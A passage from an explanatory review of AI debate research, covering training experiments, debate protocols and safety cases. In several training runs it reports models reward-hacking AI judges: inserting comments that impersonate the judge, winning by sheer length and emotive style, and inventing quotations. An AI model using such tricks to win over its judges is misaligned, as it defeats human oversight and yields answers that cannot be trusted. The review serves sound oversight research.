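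Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues fully tested the second prediction, that engaging with the opponent's reasoning would help the side with the better evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that debaters who engaged with their opponents were more likely to win, but could not tell which side had the better evidence. Liu and colleagues knew which side was right, but their debaters could not engage with each other's actual words.

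In the earlier calculation about rebuttals, accuracy is 51 percent when judges accept genuine rebuttals only about 3 percentage points more often than bogus ones. Liu and colleagues' judges also reached 51 percent in the ordinary debates, although other parts of the speeches must have affected their verdicts too. These judges had neither the story nor verified quotations from it, so when one debater said the heel marks on the carpet proved Fiona Duncan's guilt and the other said they didn't, they couldn't check the claims against the text.

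## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates?

In the detective debates, researchers chose the rhetoric and had a model add it to the speeches. A model being trained to debate has to find effective rhetoric itself, but it can try different kinds over thousands of debates and learn from the verdict in each one.

### Why training differs from prompting

A model that is only prompted to debate argues with the habits it already has. Training makes the habits that win more common, including those that were rare at first. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised model, training multiplies the odds of a habit by e^(β × a), where β is again the strength of the optimisation and a is the extra reward the habit earns. For example, a misleading trick might appear in 1 percent of a debater's speeches and raise the debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

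| Strength of optimisation (β) | Odds of the trick multiplied by | Speeches that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompting only) | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 148 | 60% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

An experiment with prompted debaters would probably not detect this trick, because the trick changes the average win rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen when there is no opponent. A small model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. Zhou kept its accuracy low by preventing it from writing out its reasoning. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The trained model's wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families. A panel of three judges that accepted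 an answer only when all three agreed passed 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent before training.

The judge can overrate a model only on answers that are wrong, so there is a limit to the damage:

**judge's acceptance rate − true accuracy ≤ 1 − true accuracy**

When the model could reason in writing and got 76 to 88 percent of problems right, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. Training against a fallible judge is therefore riskiest on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

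Zhou found one effective remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. That judge accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent for a judge only told to recompute. But it could solve most of the problems when it tried. Scalable oversight is meant for problems the judge can't solve, so the judge needs other help, such as an opposing debater.

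### AI judges in place of people

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so researchers use an AI model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. It is therefore unclear whether tricks that fool these judges would also fool people. Carro and colleagues found that debates which made people more accurate did little to improve the accuracy of most AI judges.

An AI judge may have learned from much the same data as the debaters and so share their blind spots, while people have different ones. An AI judge that never changes will also fall for the same trick every time. People may become suspicious, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did when Claude misled them, but they also get tired and bored. A debater trained against people might therefore learn different tricks, and experiments with AI judges can't show which ones.

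Some uses of debate, though, would rely on an AI judge in practice, not just in experiments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind, expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation. The record of a single task can run to millions of tokens, too much for a person to read. People would instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

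### From prompted debaters to trained ones

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested prompted debaters on nine tasks with weak AI judges. They said the study gave no direct evidence about training, but one result is relevant. In some runs, a consultant, meaning an AI that argues without an opponent, chose which answer to defend. Judges believed it about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges were slightly less likely to accept right choices but much more likely to reject wrong ones.

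*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges did better with more persuasive debaters, but it made the debaters persuasive mainly by selecting among their arguments. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to get a clear gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. Their debaters, copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, argued about stories hidden from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

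At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. After training, the model beat its untrained version 82.5 percent of the time, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, winning the judge's vote about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate.

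Their speeches suggest a reason. After training, debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story. Consultants quoted fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, its preferences among debaters matched the original judge's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they may have learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

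Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the gain, however. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three versions of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat consultancy by nine points, and seven of those came from having a case for both answers. Debates with one speech per side and no chance to reply worked as well as longer ones. Debate worked here mostly because the true answer had better quotations available, rather than because an opponent could refute a lie, as Irving and his co-authors had expected. That advantage may disappear when there is no text to quote.

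### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The largest training experiment so far has no hidden text and doesn't assign anyone an answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, trained a model on competition maths problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Each debate has four steps:

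1. A generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the generator got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got the remaining 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

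The researchers knew the true answers but kept them out of the reward and used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and again with a reward based on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

To detect reward hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0:

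**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the number of correct answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 85 percent of the time and its MCC is 0.63. If the generator then learns to make nearly everything look convincing, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. It is still right 72 percent of the time, but its MCC has dropped to 0.20.

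Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

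The critic recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge:

**(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent**

Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training there.

Both results call for caution. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one. Its estimate of a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower learning would by itself delay reward hacking, and the three runs without a critic didn't test this because they differed only in their random seed. But the debaters seem to have stopped improving about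 40 percent of the way through training, and accuracy then held steady for the rest of the run, which slow learning alone wouldn't explain as easily.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

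A weakness in a judge is dangerous partly because a trick that fools the judge may work on any type of problem, whereas mathematical skill is often specific to one type. In the experiment, a model trained on the true answers did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts earned nearly the same reward on both.

### The critic that won by length

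Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs of debate training with no limit on the critique's length. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers then told the critic to keep to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward if it wrote more. All three limits gave similar results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

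This is the clearest support yet for the prediction from the forums that length wins votes whether or not the answer is true. On ChangeMyView and debate.org, longer arguments did better, but their writers may also have known more. Here the same model wrote both the short and the long critiques, and it won against nearly every solution, so many of the solutions it beat must have been correct. The critic also learned to use bold type, capitals and phrases about catastrophic flaws, so length may not be the only reason it won, and the runs don't separate the effect of length from the effect of style.

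Training doesn't always favor length. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average. Training favors whatever works on the particular judge, and longer critiques worked on the judge in the experiment described above, where the critic had no length limit.

A critic that always wins does harm because it leaves the generator with nothing to learn from. What matters for training is how much better a correct answer pays than a wrong one:

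**training signal = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted**

Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. A correct answer is then 50 percentage points more likely to be accepted. If the critic bullies the judge into accepting only 10 percent of correct answers and 2 percent of wrong ones, the difference shrinks to 8 points, but the generator still does better by answering correctly. If the judge accepts only 2 percent of both, the generator gains nothing by solving the problem.

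The middle case may explain how a generator can improve while its judge gets worse, as happened in another 2026 experiment. Wells and colleagues trained a generator and a critic on maths problems. The generator became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better with a critic than without one. But the judge became worse, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

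| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Easier, and mostly solved at the start |
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with its reasoning cut to 768 tokens |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debating model itself |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
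| Generator's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for longer than without a critic | Became less reliable |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference largely to Wells and colleagues' easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting its reasoning. The word limit seems at least as important, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic also hacked the judge before they introduced a limit. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour develop more slowly with the stronger judge. Their published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of any of these effects is uncertain.

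Word limits can keep a critic from helping the judge catch a subtle error in a long proof, because the error may take more than 150 words to explain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less troubled by the critic's dishonesty, because only the generator's first answer is used after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. The prompt seems to make little difference to the critic's behaviour. One version included instructions that the critic's main duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions, but by late in training the critic rarely conceded.

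Training sometimes produced nothing useful. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a version of debate in which one model splits a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimates. Both started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger systems.

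### When the critic knows more than the judge

A critic can help only if it notices something the judge has missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and both then argued their case to a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone. The proposer, the critic and the judge all had access to the whole problem.

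The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of verdicts to see how often judges who were right had checked the claims themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Correct verdicts where the judge checked, without and with a critic |
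|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the proposed solution, but in the last two it was no better. In all five pairs, the debater solved more problems than the judge, and checking was easier for it than solving, so neither of these conditions was enough to make the critic better than the judge.

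The last column suggests a second condition. Where debate failed, the judge checked claims less often once a critic appeared and was more inclined to summarise the critic's argument. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critique as testimony. The two conditions failed in the same pairs, so five pairs can't show which matters more, or whether both failures just reflect weaker models.

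In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So a critic can recognise a mistake and still have trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

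In the pairs where debate worked, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one wastes an opportunity.

Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. But the critics had not been trained to win, could agree with the proposer, and seldom invented faults. They usually erred by approving a wrong answer, which left little for a rebuttal to correct.

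Rebuttals may matter mainly when training has taught the critic to lie and the judge can't check its claims alone. In another of Kenton and colleagues' runs, the judge could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. The critic learned to bluff, making up quotations and accusing the generator of misreading the question. Letting the generator reply kept the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. The replies weren't purely reasoned argument, since the generator also used capital letters and accusations.

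### Does the critic have to train as well?

If an ordinary prompted critic provides most of the benefit, developers could avoid training one that lies. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports an attempt to test this without the expense of training. Gould and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in code, logic and formal mathematics, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. Selecting the solutions the judge scored highest imitates training the generator, and selecting the critiques that led to the lowest scores imitates training the critic.

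Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score sometimes lowered accuracy while raising the generator's win rate. Adding a critic reduced this effect in code and formal mathematics. Choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy in code and logic but lowered it in formal mathematics, where letting the generator reason at greater length worked better.

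Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, training a generator against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train both. The methods may explain the disagreement. Picking the best of ten can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often. A trick that appears in 1 percent of critiques would turn up in a set of ten less than a tenth of the time:

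**1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent**

Training can reinforce such a trick each time it succeeds, until it becomes common. Over thousands of steps, a generator could also learn to get past a critic that never changes, and selecting among a few solutions wouldn't reveal this. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its test may have applied too little pressure for a better critic to matter. Its debaters couldn't reason privately, so critics often listed several errors that didn't exist before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

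Researchers could also train the judge, as a 2026 experiment did in a new version of the picture game from the original debate paper. One or two perfect players chose 4 of a picture's 36 squares, and the judge, a classifier, had to name the picture from those squares. As a lone consultant searched harder for squares that would sway a fixed judge, the consultant's answers became less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures. Adding an opponent prevented most of that decline. But debate was never more than about 3 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over random squares, which requires no players.

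The researchers then trained the judge on the squares that the players actually chose, so that it could learn how they behaved, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On handwritten digits, a judge that was told the players' answers was right 94.4 percent of the time after consultancy and between 88.3 and 94.1 percent after debate. In this game, the opponent had been useful mainly because the judge couldn't learn from its mistakes. The result may not carry over to language, since an argument, unlike a square, can give the judge reasoning that it would otherwise have to work out alone. Training the judge this way also required a correct label for every picture, which nobody would have for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

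## Can the rules of a debate or a panel of judges make up for human error?

Without an answer key, designers can't train the errors out of a judge, but they can limit the damage from them. They can write rules that leave the judge less to decide, or combine the verdicts of several judges.

### Leaving the judge one small step

In most debate experiments, the judge reads and weighs the whole exchange. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to contest. The debaters repeat this with the contested claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

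Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine an AI system that has written a large change to a program and another that reviews it. Their debate might go like this:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and defends the value.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace and claims that a library, a piece of ready-made code, doesn't behave as the author assumed.
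4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one.

The judge only has to check which version is running. A longer argument can't change the version number, and the judge never reads the parts of the code where a confident explanation might mislead them.

Irving and colleagues drew on complexity theory, which shows that perfect debaters would let a judge with modest computing power decide any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes counting exactly how many prime numbers lie below a very large number.

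Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of such a debate the judge needs to read. In the technique they use, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks Alice's result for that step against the two values that went into it. For a calculation of simple yes-or-no steps,

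**bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3**

For a calculation with a million steps, Bob's pointer takes about 20 bits and the check takes 3 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit to the pointer.

The judge in this proof is a mechanical procedure that never makes a mistake. A person who reads a whole debate can misjudge one point and still reach the right verdict, but here the verdict depends on a single check, so an error in that check makes the verdict wrong. The debaters also have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step if there is one.

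### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters may not find the false part of a dishonest argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, trace this problem to experiments with human debaters that Barnes and Christiano's team reported in 2020. A dishonest debater could break an easy question into so many hard parts that the honest debater couldn't find the false part, even when both knew it existed. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

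For example, suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. She divides the range in which the smaller factor would have to lie into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them, so he knows that one of these ten claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

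Bob can only guess an interval, which Alice then splits into ten smaller ones. The chance that he has guessed correctly every time after six rounds is one in a million, so he will almost certainly end up contesting a true claim, and the judge will rule for Alice.

Letting Bob win whenever he says an argument is suspicious wouldn't help, because he could then defeat honest arguments too. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. That is much of the work that recursive debate was supposed to save.

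### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims. These also imply a probability for each claim separately.
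4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can judge it.

In the final round,

**Alice's reward = d × (v − p)**

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and d is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds work similarly, but they compare Bob's probability with the one implied by his next set of estimates, and they count for less.

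In the prime-number example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one interval contains a factor, and that each of Alice's ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being true. These statements are consistent with each other. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

**0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0**

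Alice can't expect to profit unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always produce probabilities that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth.

Unfortunately, Bob can use the same method against a true argument. If a claim depends on ten parts and he assigns a small chance of error to each, the whole claim looks doubtful even if every part is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if she has a stable argument, meaning one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. If no part has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then

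**probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε**

A low ρ means that an argument's conclusion is hard to overturn. In the paper's example, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies are favourable, and the majority decides | 17 | about 4 |
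| 50 of 99 studies are favourable, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| Ten claims, all of which must be true | 1 | 10 |

Alice can lose when she is right but has only fragile arguments. The designers accept this because the protocol then withholds a true answer rather than endorsing a false one. Fragility also weakens the training signal. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(k+1), where k is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/6,250,000 if ρ is 50.

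The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the paper's July 2026 revision corrects. There is also little evidence yet that models can learn to play such a game well, and Guan and Hou's small models did not.

### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or pick one part for further debate, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

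Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim when in fact fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must be false, so by picking one at random, Bob has about a one in four chance of landing on a lie. If Alice lies again about that part, and again at a third level, the chance that Bob catches her in a single debate is

**(1/4)³ = 1/64**

About 190 debates would give Bob a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once. Checking every part at all three levels would mean checking 970,299 claims.

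This protocol makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. By contrast, the prover-estimator guarantee applies only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box that can be consulted but has no known structure.

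The mathematics still depends on the judge answering the smallest questions correctly. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims. If one ruling against Alice were enough to convict her, an honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of being convicted within 190 debates. A designer could instead compare how often debaters lose, but an honest Alice would lose 1 percent of debates and a lying one about 2.5 percent, so it would take many more debates to tell them apart.

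### When the debate has to stop

Even a judge who never misreads evidence can get the answer wrong if the debate is too short. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey showed this with a simple model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world. The judge updates perfectly on each fact but hears only a fixed number of them.

If each debater has ten turns and the answer depends on no more than ten facts, the honest debater can reveal all of them and the truth wins. If the answer depends on eleven, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

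- A claim may be true only if many facts all hold. The honest debater has to reveal every one, while the liar only has to avoid helping.
- Each new fact may reverse the answer, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last or never learns enough to decide.
- A misleading fact may take one or more turns to explain away, so the liar can keep raising such facts until time runs out.

Limits on length therefore have a cost, even though word limits stopped critics from winning by length in Kenton and colleagues' training runs.

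Debate works best in this model when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The facts then add up on the log-odds scale, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the debaters present their strongest evidence first, one side is ahead by ten to one, and the other side's latest fact only doubled its odds. Three more facts from the losing side could multiply its odds by at most eight, so they can't change the verdict.

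The model also suggests a practical test, which is to swap the order of the speakers. If this makes a large difference to the result, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. Liu and colleagues' detective debates can't be checked this way, because they used only one speaking order for each story.

### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to allow for mistakes in the judge's answers. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

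Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, can also choose a rule for rejecting some of the judge's answers and replace them with whatever he likes, as long as the rule covers no more than a share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit. A conclusion that rests on one human answer would usually fail, while one supported by many different kinds of question might survive.

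The share of questions that people get right depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are right about 99 percent of the questions they normally meet. Debaters who train to win might steer them towards rare, strange questions, all from the other 1 percent. The judge could then be wrong in every debate even though the assumption holds. Researchers can see which questions the debates produce, but they may not know the normal mix.

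The rule would also be far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide which answers to reject, and testing Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff might have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no answer key. Dai also offered a discouraging analogy to a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, with a judge who answers questions about programs. Only a tiny fraction of possible questions bear on that program, so Bob could reject every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her case without the judge.

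Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to choose ε. In some areas, researchers could compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε about as high as useful progress allows, which may be less caution than people's actual error rate requires. Irving also didn't address Dai's analogy.

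Another commenter pointed out that errors depend on circumstances. A tired judge may make fairly random mistakes, while a manipulated judge makes mistakes in a direction someone else has chosen. A single value of ε doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What a safety case would have to show about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system, slightly better than humans, that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue for four claims:

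1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. Playing it well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the system that way while it is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues assume that people's random mistakes will average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by appeals to bias or emotion. Someone has to show that these systematic mistakes stay below a limit. A model would judge most debates in place of people, so its departures from human judgment have to stay below a limit too.

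Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the people with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers. In other fields, researchers could at least look for known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over, that there may be biases nobody has thought of, and that nobody knows how low the limit on systematic error should be. Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories is close to such a trial debate. It found an 8.6-point shift towards whichever side used the rhetoric, which is the kind of systematic error that the safety case would have to limit.

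Buhl and colleagues' sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgments, partly because people should be less biased about technical questions. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case on this basis.

They also point out that if judges see only the smallest claims, a debater could get away with using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. For example, Alice might show that a system is "reliable" because it always gives the same answer, and elsewhere rely on the claim that "reliable" systems give correct answers. A judge who saw only one of these parts might find nothing wrong. Cross-examination can expose this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't, so narrowing the judge's task creates some opportunities for rhetoric while removing others.

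*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism by comparing these safety cases with established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas work on AI alignment has tended to produce a justification after development is finished. By the engineers' standard, developers would have to keep looking for new errors among their judges after deployment, because a debater that continues to train may continue to find them.

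### When a majority helps

Combining several judges can reduce random mistakes within a single debate. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, then

**probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

This is the simplest case of the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The 58 percent in the table is close to the accuracy of individual judges after Carro and colleagues' debates, and the 45 percent represents judges who share a bias.

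| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% of the time | 62% | 67% | about 95% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 39% | about 16% |

A large panel makes a small advantage nearly decisive, and it does the same with a small shared error.

Judges can also share errors on particular questions even when they are right more often than not on average, as in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues. If the judges had voted independently in panels of seven, the majority would have been right about 77 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first (up from 63 percent for a single judge) and 31 percent when it spoke second (down from 41 percent). The average is 54 percent, only two points better than a single judge.

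Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. A variation on the table shows why diversity could help. Suppose a misleading trick lowers a judge's accuracy from 58 to 45 percent. The majority of a seven-member jury is right 39 percent of the time if the trick works on every member, and 55 percent of the time if it works on only three. But a debater rewarded for winning the majority's vote would have a reason to look for tricks that work on most of the jury.

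In tests with real panels, voting raised the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges by only a few percentage points, and larger panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist to make them assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict. In courts, such aids have reduced the differences between judges' decisions. This consistency would help if the checklist led judges to better evidence, but judges can also become more consistent by making the same mistake.

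### Talking before answering

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a case where discussion helped, although discussion would seem to violate jury theory's assumption that votes are independent. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, and finally gave revised individual answers.

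Navajas and colleagues report that averaging everyone's first answers reduced the error by 52 percent compared with individual estimates. Averaging the groups' answers reduced it further, and the average of as few as four groups was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individuals.

The groups most often reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", according to Delaware Public Media, though they could have followed their most confident members instead. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* lists a 2025 follow-up by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, which attributes the benefit to groups breaking a problem into parts, for instance by estimating the height of one floor and the number of floors. Recursive debate also relies on breaking problems into parts.

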